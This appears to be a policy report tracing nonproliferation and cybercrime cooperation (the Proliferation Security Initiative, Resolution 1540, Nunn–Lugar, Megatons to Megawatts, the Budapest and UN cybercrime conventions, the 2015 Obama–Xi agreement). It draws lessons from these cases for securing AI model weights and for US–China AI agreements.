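The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) has grown from 11 states to 116, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *APER Joint Statement* (2025). PSI's *Endorsing States List* (2024) includes Malaysia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, but not China, India, Pakistan, South Africa or Russia. However, Nikitin counted Russia in 2018 among the 21 states that planned PSI's exercises.

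The initiative covers only commercial transport, so it could not have stopped a Pakistani military plane that reportedly collected missiles from North Korea in 2002. Its results are also hard to measure. American officials claimed in 2006 that it had helped stop more than 30 shipments, but Nikitin points out that governments might have stopped them anyway. Boese's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* examines five cases that Washington disclosed in 2008. In one, a government refused an export licence, and in another, a government refused to let a plane cross its airspace. Four of the five transfers already violated national law or UN resolutions.

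Some American officials also counted the BBC China as a PSI success, but John Wolf, who then ran nonproliferation at the State Department, called it a separate operation. The initiative grew in response to a Pakistani smuggling ring, but Boese adds that Washington meant to use it against Iran, North Korea and Syria, not against friends such as India and Pakistan.

### Resolution 1540 in practice

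The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, two months after Malaysian police found that SCOPE had broken no law. The resolution requires states to control exports, including those of private traders and engineers like the ones who supplied Khan's customers. Its duty to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors did not cover the customers themselves, because they were governments. China and Russia, which both voted for the resolution, evidently found a duty that applies to all states easier to accept than US-led searches at sea.

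The United Nations records that 185 member states have submitted reports on their measures under the resolution and 8 have not. But a state can report measures that it only plans to take, and the committee that monitors compliance has no power to inspect or punish. Only 48 states have drawn up voluntary plans for carrying out the main provisions.

More than twenty years after the resolution, some important places still lack export controls. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN disarmament office, reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export control laws. Poorer countries often lack the staff to write and enforce such laws, and 24 states had asked the committee for help. In March 2026 the United States had to present the committee's annual report to the Security Council because the committee did not yet have a chair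 for the year. Several posts in its group of experts were also vacant. All Council members nonetheless affirmed the resolution's importance. The committee's mandate runs until November 2032, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022).

The resolution seems to have established a rule that no government openly rejects, without ensuring that most governments can enforce it. That is still an improvement on 2003, because a country with a law can at least prosecute someone like Tahir. A similar resolution on AI could probably win Chinese and American votes, but smugglers would again look for countries that had agreed to it and done little else.

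### Copied bomb designs and copied model weights

Khan sold Libya a nearly complete set of blueprints and manuals for a Chinese warhead tested in 1966. Inspectors sealed the paper documents and moved them to Washington.

Digital designs were much harder to recover. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized over 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files from Urs Tinner, his brother and his father, and found designs for smaller and more advanced warheads. The Swiss government later destroyed the files, but by then investigators had reportedly found the same material on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. A senior IAEA official asked Albright how anyone could recover the designs without knowing who had them.

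Yet Libya was still far from a bomb in 2003. It first succeeded in testing a single centrifuge only in 2000, three years after receiving 20 complete machines, and it never enriched uranium. None of the rotating parts for its 10,000 newer centrifuges arrived. A South African workshop had tried and failed to make the rotors, the hardest part to make. Governments still had years to intercept the equipment after the designs leaked.

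They would have no such second chance with the weights of an AI model that is good at cyberattacks. Someone who copies the weights and rents enough chips can have a working model within hours, with nothing for customs officers to find. At an exercise near Tokyo in December 2025, PSI members repeated a call to address "intangible technology transfers", but the live training took place at sea and in port.

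The comparison with a blueprint holds better for biological weapons, because even after the weights have leaked, governments can still control some of the materials an attacker needs.

Khan could sell a 35-year-old warhead design because the physics had not changed. A stolen AI model would probably lose much of its value for cyberattacks within a few years, as defenders use newer models to find and fix the flaws it could exploit, but its information about pathogens would stay useful for much longer.

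The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill about 1,000 gigabytes, a thousand times as much as the Tinners' files that the Swiss seized. Sending them over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, so a company that limits and monitors outgoing traffic has a chance to notice. An employee could instead carry the weights out on a portable drive, much as Khan left Almelo with his copies.

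Theft and publication also call for different responses. Thieves who hope to profit have a reason to restrict copies, since any buyer could resell the model and compete with them, and investigators may be able to find them before the model spreads. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can download them without going through a smuggling ring that investigators could break up.

Washington and Beijing both want to stop criminals and North Korea from stealing their best models, but they may be willing to share little more than general security advice. The defences that keep out a criminal gang also keep out the rival's spies, so each government would be helping to protect secrets that its own intelligence service would like to steal.

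## US–Russian work on nuclear security, 1991 to 2022

From the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 until 2014, the United States paid for fences, alarms and better records at highly secret sites where Russia kept nuclear weapons and the material to make them. It wanted to keep the weapons and material from terrorists and from governments such as Iran's and Iraq's, which American officials believed were looking for bomb material in the former Soviet republics.

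### What went missing

Soviet nuclear security had relied on closed borders and KGB surveillance of everyone who handled bomb material. Matthew Bunn, who worked on the problem in Bill Clinton's White House, describes conditions after the Soviet collapse in a chapter of Bidgood and Potter's *End of an Era* (2021). Fences had holes, bolt cutters from a hardware store could open the padlocks, and many sites had no detector to catch someone leaving with uranium in a briefcase. Some workers went months without pay. Building 116 at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow held enough highly enriched uranium (HEU) for a bomb, behind a fence almost hidden by weeds.

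In 1992 a worker at Luch, a Russian nuclear company, stole 1.5 kilograms of weapon-grade highly enriched uranium (HEU), a little at a time over several months, and nobody there noticed. In 1993 thieves took more HEU from other places, including at least two naval facilities. In 1994 police found several kilograms of HEU in a parked car in Prague, and plutonium was found in Munich on a plane from Moscow.

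So material certainly went missing, but nobody knows how much, because inventories were too poor to show whether other thefts had succeeded. The Luch theft alone disproves the 2005 claim by Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, that Russia had lost "not as little as a gram's worth". The seized quantities were small, however, and no evidence has emerged that any state or terrorist group built a weapon from stolen Russian material. But buyers did exist. A Russian court case in 2003 revealed that a businessman had offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium to sell to a foreign client.

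### The Nunn–Lugar programme

In December 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed a law, proposed by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help the Soviet successor states secure and dismantle their weapons. The program, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction, grew from $400 million a year in the Pentagon's budget to over $1 billion a year across three departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. The *Boston Globe*, as cited by DefenceTalk, estimated that about $2 billion in total was spent on protecting Russian bomb material.

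The official totals come from DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), which the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency kept for Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

| | Stock around 1994 | Done by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 |
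| Warhead storage sites secured | – | 24 |
| Train shipments of warheads | – | 616 |

These numbers are a better measure of work done than of danger removed. Deactivating a warhead takes it out of service but does not necessarily destroy it, and Russia had already agreed by treaty to give up many of these weapons. The count of 24 storage sites also excludes work by the US Department of Energy, which secured other warhead sites and many buildings that held HEU or plutonium.

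Access was the hardest thing to agree on. Russian site managers had spent their careers keeping American spies out, and at first Russia allowed joint work only at sites handling uranium that was not enriched enough for a bomb. In 1994 Siegfried Hecker, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, proposed that American and Russian laboratories deal with each other directly, buy Russian equipment where they could, and be flexible about what counted as proof that the work had been done. Yearly spending on securing nuclear material rose from $2 million in 1994 to over $100 million in 1997.

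Russia did not allow Americans into the plants where it assembled its warheads, so the US laboratories accepted photographs and equipment records as evidence of the work done there. New managers at the Department of Energy then insisted on seeing in person everything the department paid for. Work at the assembly plants stopped and never resumed, and Russian experts who had vouched for the Americans to Russia's security services felt betrayed.

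The Pentagon had similar trouble. In 1997 it agreed to supply fencing and sensors for 50 warhead sites, but much of the equipment sat in warehouses for years while the two sides argued about visits. Byron Gardner, an American laboratory expert, got around this in September 1998. Without anyone's permission, he met a Russian admiral, Nikolai Yurasov, in a Moscow bar and proposed that they secure the Russian navy's warheads together. Yurasov considered the idea too sensitive to discuss by telephone or email, so he promised to send a one-word answer, which was yes. Other branches of the Russian military later asked for the same help.

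For the most secret sites, Americans gave their Russian counterparts a unique object, and the Russians photographed the new equipment with the object in the frame. The photograph proved where and when they had taken it and revealed little else. Over the years, Americans visited most of Russia's warhead storage sites and most of its buildings that held bomb material. In return, Russian experts visited nearly all the main plants of the American weapons complex.

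### The uranium in Kazakhstan

In 1993 the director of a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, offered to sell an American diplomat, Andy Weber, what he claimed was 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. RFE/RL reports that the uranium had been there since a Soviet submarine project ended in 1981, and that Moscow had apparently forgotten about it. Weber and an American engineer took samples in March 1994 and confirmed that the uranium was about 90 percent enriched. Six hundred kilograms at that enrichment would be enough for about 21 bombs by the IAEA's rough threshold.

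The National Security Archive (2014) reconstructs the operation, Project Sapphire, from declassified papers. A team of 31 Americans arrived in secret and spent four weeks, six days a week and twelve hours a day, packing the uranium into 448 shipping containers. On November 20 and 21, two large military aircraft flew it to Delaware, refuelling in the air, and trucks took it to Oak Ridge in Tennessee for dilution. (Estimates of the weight range from 581 to 599 kilograms.)

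Kazakhstan's government had good reasons to agree. It had promised to give up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, it wanted American friendship, and it received compensation. Russia helped mainly by not interfering. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reports that, according to Kazakh sources, President Nursultan Nazarbayev acted with Russia's full knowledge.

The operation was quick because it required one willing owner, one shipment and no lasting access to anyone's secrets. A rival can tolerate such an operation even if it would never let the same team into its own plants.

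### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested a much larger project in which the United States would buy the uranium from Soviet warheads as fuel for power stations. The United States and Russia signed a 20-year agreement in February 1993 covering 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU), enough for about 20,000 warheads.

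Russia diluted the highly enriched uranium at its own plants, which kept their staff employed and kept details of the uranium's composition secret. In a typical year the plants mixed 30 tonnes of uranium containing 90 percent uranium-235 with 885 tonnes containing 1.5 percent. This produced 915 tonnes at about 4.4 percent, which is suitable for power reactors but unusable in a bomb.

Timbie (2004), a State Department official who worked on the agreement, points out in *Energy from Bombs* that diluting bomb uranium is a wasteful way to make fuel. Preparing the weaker uranium for the mix took about 4 million units of enrichment work, while the finished fuel was equivalent to 5.5 million units. The scheme made sense only as a way of getting rid of bomb material. American monitors visited four Russian plants and attached instruments to the pipes where the mixing took place, and Russians could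 inspect the American plants that received the fuel.

#### How commercial interests nearly ended it

Trade gave both sides a reason to continue, but American companies were also the biggest threat to the deal. In its last years the Soviet Union had sold uranium in the United States at very low prices, and American producers and a trade union had asked for protection. By mid-1992 importers of Russian uranium had to post a deposit or bond worth 116 percent of its price, which effectively kept it out of the American market.

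Negotiators found an exemption, but it covered only part of what Russia was selling. Power companies usually buy raw uranium from a mine and pay someone else to enrich it, so the diluted Russian fuel counted as two products, raw uranium and enrichment. The buyer, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), paid promptly for the enrichment, which made up about two thirds of the value. USEC had no use for the matching raw uranium, and trade limits kept Russia from selling it to other American buyers.

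Russia would not keep delivering fuel for two thirds of its value. By the end of 1998 deliveries were 9 tonnes behind schedule, and they stopped for more than six months. The two governments rescued the deal in March 1999. Congress provided $325 million to buy two years' worth of the uranium Russia had not been paid for, three Western companies got an option to buy most of what followed, and Russia could take home whatever they did not buy. Deliveries halted again in May 2000, when a Swiss company tried to collect an old debt by seizing Russia's earnings. President Clinton used emergency powers to protect the money, and deliveries resumed.

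After USEC became a private company in 1998, market prices fell and it asked the US government to compensate it for continuing to buy Russian fuel at a fixed price. It dropped the request after officials began interviewing possible replacements, evidently because it preferred handling the Russian fuel to competing with another firm that handled it.

#### Why Russia kept delivering

Russian nationalists attacked the deal as robbery. In 1999 Alexey Mitrofanov, a committee chairman in the Russian parliament, proposed that parliament consider withdrawing. Vladimir Rybachenkov of the foreign ministry defended the agreement at the hearing, which he later described in Pavlov and Rybachenkov's *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*. He argued that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of HEU and that its nuclear industry badly needed the dollars. The defence and atomic energy ministries supported him,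 and parliament rejected the proposal. That year the deal brought in almost 3 percent of the Russian government's revenue.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Way Forward for US-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation* adds that the payments gave Russian plants, the towns around them and the responsible agencies a stake in the agreement. Americans also came to depend on it, because the fuel generated about a tenth of their electricity. A government that wanted to withdraw would have had to justify the decision to people at home who stood to lose money or electricity.

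Russia delivered the last fuel in 2013. Pavlov and Rybachenkov put Russia's total revenue from the programme at up to $17 billion. Centrus, USEC's successor, describes the programme in *Megatons to Megawatts* as having cost taxpayers nothing, but that leaves out the $325 million rescue.

Moscow did not extend the agreement because it wanted its remaining surplus HEU for its own nuclear industry. It would also soon be able to sell ordinary reactor fuel directly to American power companies, under a 2008 change to the trade rules. That trade continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Congress did not ban it until 2024, and allowed waivers until 2028. The commercial trade outlasted almost all other US–Russian nuclear cooperation, but by then it was no longer removing any bomb material.

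### From assistance to joint leadership

The September 11 attacks in 2001 made nuclear terrorism seem much more likely, and Russia had its own reasons to worry. The general in charge of its warheads reported that terrorists had been scouting storage sites whose locations were secret. In 2004 Chechen terrorists seized a school in Beslan, and more than 300 people died, over half of them children.

Even so, the work did not speed up for years. Bunn and his colleague Anthony Wier calculated that the two countries secured less nuclear material in the two years after September 11 than in the two years before. At the 2003 rate, they would have needed another 13 years to finish.

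In early 2005 American officials showed Ivanov satellite photographs of Russian warhead sites, including some where trees had fallen across the fences. The Russian general responsible for the warheads later confirmed that some of the concerns were valid. Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed in Bratislava that February to finish the planned security work by the end of 2008. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Roth 2015) describes what followed as arguably the most successful period of the whole effort. The deadline was partly symbolic, since Moscow let work continue after it, but the two sides had installed almost all the major equipment they planned by the time cooperation broke down.

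The United States and Russia also agreed to return to Russia the highly enriched uranium that it and the Soviet Union had supplied to research reactors abroad. Space Daily reports that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, counted 2,136 kilograms returned from 14 countries between 2002 and early 2015. That would be enough for about 85 bombs.

In July 2006 Bush and Putin launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which their countries co-chaired. NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)* lists 90 members and dozens of workshops and exercises. In one exercise, Kazakhstan and eight other states practised responding to terrorists who had seized a nuclear plant. Members endorsed eight principles, including better protection for nuclear material and no safe haven for nuclear terrorists. These principles were declarations, and the initiative had no inspectors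 and no way to penalise a member that ignored them. It mostly trained officials to detect smuggled material and respond to an attack, which did not require any country to open its weapons sites.

President Barack Obama's Nuclear Security Summits, held every two years from 2010 to 2016, put pressure on leaders to make promises, because arriving with nothing to announce was embarrassing. Some of the promises led to action. Ukraine pledged in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, and the last of it left for Russia in 2012. A treaty amendment that requires states to protect civilian nuclear material came into force in May 2016, after years of pressure at the summits for more countries to ratify it. The leaders also endorsed the goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, but they did not meet it. Their commitments dealt mainly with civilian stocks, although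 armed forces hold most of the world's bomb material.

### How the cooperation ended

Moscow had begun to withdraw well before the war in Ukraine.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Russia announces it will leave a centre that funds civilian research by former weapons scientists |
| June 2013 | The Nunn–Lugar agreement with Russia expires, and a narrower one replaces it |
| March–May 2014 | After the annexation of Crimea, Washington suspends nuclear energy cooperation and most laboratory exchanges |
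| November 2014 | Russia refuses to help prepare the 2016 summit |
| December 2014 | Russia ends American-funded security work at most of its nuclear sites |
| 2016 | Russia stays away from the last summit, suspends an agreement on surplus plutonium and ends two others on nuclear research |
| 2022 | The Global Initiative pauses all official meetings |

The new agreement in 2013 left out the Russian defence ministry, as Horner and Collina report in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*, and so ended the joint work on warhead sites. This was a larger change than the White House's announcement suggested. *United States and the Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013) said that the agreement "reinforces our longstanding partnership". Russia had objected for years to a clause that shielded the United States from almost all liability for accidents. Bunn says the clause would have made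 Russia responsible even for deliberate sabotage by American staff.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, still attended the summit in The Hague on March 24, 2014, less than a week after Russia annexed Crimea. Washington tried to keep nuclear security out of the dispute. It cut off cooperation on nuclear energy and science, which Russia valued, but hoped to continue the security work because that mattered to the United States. Roth finds it unsurprising that Moscow responded by ending the security work. Congress was also losing interest, and that December it withheld the $92.3 million requested for the coming year.

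When the work stopped, planned improvements at eight Rosatom sites were unfinished, according to the Arms Control Association (2015). An American official expected Russia to pay for them itself. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it did, because they have known much less about Russian nuclear security since 2014 (Bunn and Kovchegin, *Nuclear security in Russia*, 2017).

Some joint work continued. The two countries kept returning highly enriched uranium from other states and later worked with China to remove it from reactors in Africa. In 2015 they backed a joint investigation of chemical attacks in Syria. Putin praised the Global Initiative as late as June 2019, in a message that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation relayed. The Initiative was paused in 2022 "until further notice", and NTI's record showed no resumption as of its last update, in April 2026.

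### Fear, money, dominance and personal ties

Shared fear of terrorism did not keep most of the security work going after Russia annexed Crimea, even though Islamic State's capture of the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014 gave both governments an obvious reason to continue. Fear had helped to start the cooperation, and it led the presidents to get involved after Beslan. It probably also explains why Moscow kept the Global Initiative going for eight years after Crimea, when it had dropped most of the other work. But the initiative required very little of either side, and it too stopped in 2022.

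American officials worried most about theft by insiders, while some Russian experts doubted that such theft was likely. In 2010, however, Russia removed the commander of a warhead storage site, reportedly in part because he was accused of stealing American money meant for security.

Russia's need for money best fits the timing of its cooperation. Russia accepted foreign visitors when it could not pay its guards, and became less willing as its economy recovered. But work also slowed in 1997, when Russia still needed the money, because the Department of Energy changed the terms and imposed technical standards that Russian experts were not allowed to read.

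That high-handedness did more harm as Russia grew richer. Bunn told PRI (2015) that after the Ukraine crisis no Russian politician could keep accepting that "Russia is a weak country that needs US help". Paying for nearly everything had given Washington control over the work but also made it humiliating for Russia. The uranium deal was easier to defend in Russia because it was a sale rather than aid.

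How well the money was spent depended on personal ties. Talmadge argues in *Striking a Balance* that the work went best when governments set the goals and secured the funding while scientists built trust and ran the projects, and that it faltered when officials took over too much. Gardner's meeting in the bar supports that view. But friendships could not protect the programme from presidents' decisions. Nikolai Ponomarev-Stepnoi, who had helped bring the Russian navy into the programme, told the Pulitzer Center after Russia annexed Crimea that communication had fallen to "not even at zero but negative".

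China can pay for its own security, so the United States could not gain access to Chinese AI laboratories by paying for theirs, as it did at Russian storage sites. An agreement on AI would therefore have to begin with what Russia was willing to accept in 2006, when it no longer needed help, such as joint exercises and work in other countries. The photographs from Russia's warhead plants suggest how the United States and China might go a little further. A Chinese company could run a safety test that included questions American experts chose at the last minute, and send back the answers without revealing the model's weights, though it could still substitute a weaker model.

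## Cybercrime cooperation and states that shelter hackers

Russia and the United States both wanted to prevent the theft of Russian uranium. Their interests differ on hackers, because a gang in Russia that robs only foreigners does Russia little harm and may be useful to it. Most of the methods foreign police can use against such gangs depend on help from the country where the hackers live.

### How police pursue hackers abroad

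Suppose a gang breaks into an American hospital's network through a rented server in the Netherlands. American investigators first ask Dutch police to preserve the server's records, because hosting companies routinely delete them. They then send a formal request for legal assistance, a Dutch court orders the company to hand over the data, and the evidence goes to the United States, often months later. Many countries lack the laws to do this. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* reports that 54 percent of states had specific powers to secure electronic evidence at the end of 2025.

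Russia and China do not extradite their own citizens, so American prosecutors often have to wait for a suspect to travel before they can put a hacker on trial. In 2025, at the FBI's request, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, whom the United States accuses of hacking for the Chinese state during the COVID-19 pandemic. Italy then extradited him, which FDD's *U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy* (2026) calls rare. A conviction may not keep a hacker in prison. In August 2024 the United States returned two convicted Russian hackers, Roman Seleznev and Vladislav Klyushin, in a prisoner exchange.

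Police can seize hackers' equipment even when they can't reach the hackers themselves. In Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, European and American authorities took over servers that ransomware gangs relied on and published videos aimed at the suspects. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) But gangs can rebuild. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a 2025 report by the American security company Recorded Future, counted at least 21 new ransomware operations that openly advertised for partners after the first raids.

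### The Budapest and UN conventions

The Budapest Convention of 2001, drawn up by the Council of Europe, was the first international treaty on computer crime. Its members outlaw the same basic acts, give their police powers to preserve and collect data, and keep a contact point open around the clock for urgent requests. The convention had 82 parties in June 2026, including the United States, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). A newer protocol would speed up access to electronic evidence, but it had four of the five ratifications it needed to take effect.

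Russia and China never joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Russia objected mainly to an article that lets police obtain data stored in another country, without asking that country's government, if someone entitled to disclose the data agrees. Russia proposed a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted one in December 2024, and 72 states, including Russia and China, signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

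Ninety-six states have signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime, but only 3 of the 40 needed to bring it into force have ratified it (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Signatories include Britain, Canada and two thirds of the European Union's members, but not the United States. Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam all attached reservations or declarations when they ratified, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Even Russia plans to ratify with reservations. It had wanted the treaty to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but the final text deals with offences such as hacking and fraud (Meduza, *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*).

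Human rights groups still object to how much evidence the treaty would make governments share. Its cooperation rules cover electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, so a government that jails its critics for that long could ask for their messages. A state may refuse a request it believes is meant to punish someone for political opinions, but an autocracy that wants to help another will not refuse, and the treaty leaves most safeguards to each country's own law.

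Governments also disagree about who may observe how they carry out the treaty. At a January 2026 meeting, they failed to agree on how far outside groups could take part in future conferences. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, warn that some proposals would restrict references to particular countries' situations. Such a rule would make it hard to point out that a member was sheltering criminals.

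Neither treaty can stop governments from sheltering hackers. Both let a government refuse to extradite its own citizens if it submits the case to its own prosecutors, who decide what charges to bring and how vigorously to pursue them.

### Russian hackers and the security services

American indictments have described Russian officials working with criminals they were supposed to arrest. In 2017 the Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing the theft of data from about 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers they allegedly used, Alexsey Belan, was already on the FBI's list of most wanted cybercriminals. According to the indictment, the officers gave him information that helped him avoid detection, and he used his access to Yahoo to make money for himself.

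Leaked messages from the ransomware gang Conti and the closely linked group Trickbot suggest that such arrangements were common. Recorded Future found that a senior member known as "Professor" gave Russian military intelligence a list, possibly of past victims. He also knew that contacts in the foreign intelligence service wanted material on COVID-19. The gang reportedly targeted people connected to the investigative group Bellingcat for the FSB.

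This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since criminals may exaggerate their connections and Recorded Future describes some of it as anecdotal. Russia's inaction is easier to establish. In 2025, German police named Vitalii Kovalev as the leader of Conti and Trickbot, and three other alleged members joined him on the European Union's most-wanted list. As of October 2025, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of the four.

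Hackers who want protection follow a tacit rule against attacking Russia or the other former Soviet republics in its Commonwealth of Independent States. Some write software that shuts down on computers whose language is set to Russian. Recorded Future reports that ransomware operators now also rule out attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. China therefore has less reason than the United States to press Moscow about these gangs.

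### The arrest and release of REvil members

On May 7, 2021, a ransomware attack by a gang called DarkSide led Colonial Pipeline to shut the line that carries almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. At a meeting in Geneva in June, President Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits, and the two agreed to have their experts discuss cyberattacks. In July another gang, REvil, used the software company Kaseya to reach thousands of businesses, and Biden called Putin to demand action.

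On January 14, 2022, the FSB announced raids across Russia and the detention of 14 suspected REvil members. It said it had acted on information from the United States. An American official welcomed the arrests and said one of the men was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack.

Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks later. In April a Russian Security Council official, Oleg Khramov, said that the United States had closed the channel on cybersecurity and withdrawn from the talks. The REvil case continued without American help, but it no longer had much to do with ransomware.

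Only eight of the 14 suspects came to court, on charges involving stolen payment cards, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). In October 2024 four of them received prison terms of up to about six years. The other four received five-year sentences in June 2025 but were released because the court counted their time in detention toward the sentence. The court also confiscated three cars and more than $1 million from two of them.

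Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian member whom Russia could not protect, fared much worse. Police arrested him as he crossed into Poland in 2021, and he was in American custody within months. Jones (2025) reports that an American court sentenced him to almost 14 years in prison and ordered him to repay $16 million.

Moscow, which would soon need something to bargain with, may have made the arrests as a gesture to Washington. But the men spent more than three years in detention, and other Russian hackers could not have been sure they would avoid the same punishment. The arrests at least show that the FSB could find ransomware suspects when it wanted to.

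### Hackers for hire in China

Chinese agencies have hired hackers more openly, as contractors. In February 2024 someone posted internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese security company, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The documents revealed that the company had tried to break into foreign governments' computers for Chinese officials, as Nextgov's *US charges 12 Chinese nationals for hacks into government systems* (2025) describes. A year later American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security.

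The Justice Department's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* alleges that the Chinese company i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of China's two security ministries and charged them about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. Its alleged targets included the US Defense Intelligence Agency, newspapers in New York and the foreign ministries of India and South Korea. No court has tested the allegations because the defendants remain at large.

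Prosecutors allege that i-Soon also hacked targets on its own initiative and then offered the data to different bureaus. A company that does this takes a commercial risk, though it already knows several possible buyers.

That practice would complicate an agreement to keep AI from non-state actors, because a contractor could work for the state one day and for itself the next. If Beijing promised to make Chinese AI companies cut off criminals, it would probably not treat i-Soon's successors as criminals, even though American victims would notice no difference between the two.

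### North Korea

North Korea's government commits cybercrime itself. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the largest such theft on record at the time. UN experts have concluded that the country uses stolen money to pay for its weapons programmes. Requests for evidence or extradition are useless in this case because they would go to the government that ordered the crime. North Korea has nevertheless signed the UN convention, according to the Global Initiative, a research group on organised crime.

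Other governments have more influence over the people who help North Korea turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash. In 2020 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with laundering more than $100 million for North Korean hackers. China could stop more of this laundering than the United States can, because many of the brokers live there or use Chinese banks. But the great powers cooperate less than they used to. In March 2024 Russia, which had received North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea and documented its thefts.

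### The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi

In 2015 the United States persuaded China to promise not to hack foreign companies for trade secrets that would help its own firms. Chinese hackers had been doing this for years, and American officials had accused Chinese military units of passing stolen secrets to Chinese companies. The Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and by August 2015 President Barack Obama's administration was preparing sanctions on companies that benefited from the theft.

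The sanctions would have spoiled Xi Jinping's first state visit to Washington that September. China sent a senior Communist Party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. Shortly before the visit, Chinese police arrested several hackers at American request for the first time, according to The Register's *China cuffs hackers at US request to stave off sanctions* (2015).

The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) gives the terms that Obama and Xi announced on September 25:

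- Each country would respond promptly to requests for information and help about malicious cyber activity, and cooperate in investigating attacks from its territory, as far as its laws allowed.
- Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking to give companies a commercial advantage.
- Both would promote norms of behaviour for states in cyberspace and set up a group of senior experts to discuss them.
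- Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well each side answered requests, with a hotline for urgent problems.

The agreement left both governments free to spy on each other for national security. This exception suited the United States, which did a lot of such spying and maintained that it did not steal secrets for American companies. China was giving up more, at least on paper. The agreement provided no way to distinguish commercial theft from security spying and set no penalty for breaking the promise.

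#### The fall in intrusions

Chinese intrusions did fall. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and found 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them on American networks. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts how many of these break-ins were active in each month. The approximate figures below, based on FireEye's data, come from Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* and from The Cipher Brief.

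| | Active intrusions |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 |
| Early 2015 | Just over 30 |
| Around the September 2015 agreement | About 24 |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 10 |

About two thirds of the fall came before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused most of it. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014 and points to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure. Xi was centralising control of military hackers and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain. Still, intrusions more than halved again in the eight months after the agreement, a faster rate of decline than before.

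Some of the decline may not be real. FireEye could count only what it and its customers detected, and one sceptic told the Christian Science Monitor that the sample was small. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have wanted only to avoid getting caught, and may have been moving the work from easily detected military units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security. Hackers may also have chosen other victims. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a finding by the security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

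American pressure still seems to have helped. The indictments came just as the decline began, and China made concessions when sanctions were imminent. Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency accused China in 2018 of breaking the agreement, but also said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since it was made, the South China Morning Post reported.

#### How the agreement eroded

Britain obtained a similar promise from China within a month, and the G20 group of large economies adopted almost the same words in November 2015. The ministers' dialogue held its first round that December. A successor dialogue under President Donald Trump met in October 2017 and then lapsed.

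In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three men from Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble for commercial gain. By late 2018 several security companies were reporting new Chinese attacks on American businesses, but it was less clear whether these broke the agreement. Christopher Painter, who had helped negotiate it, told Inside Cybersecurity that a 2018 US trade report did not clearly establish a violation.

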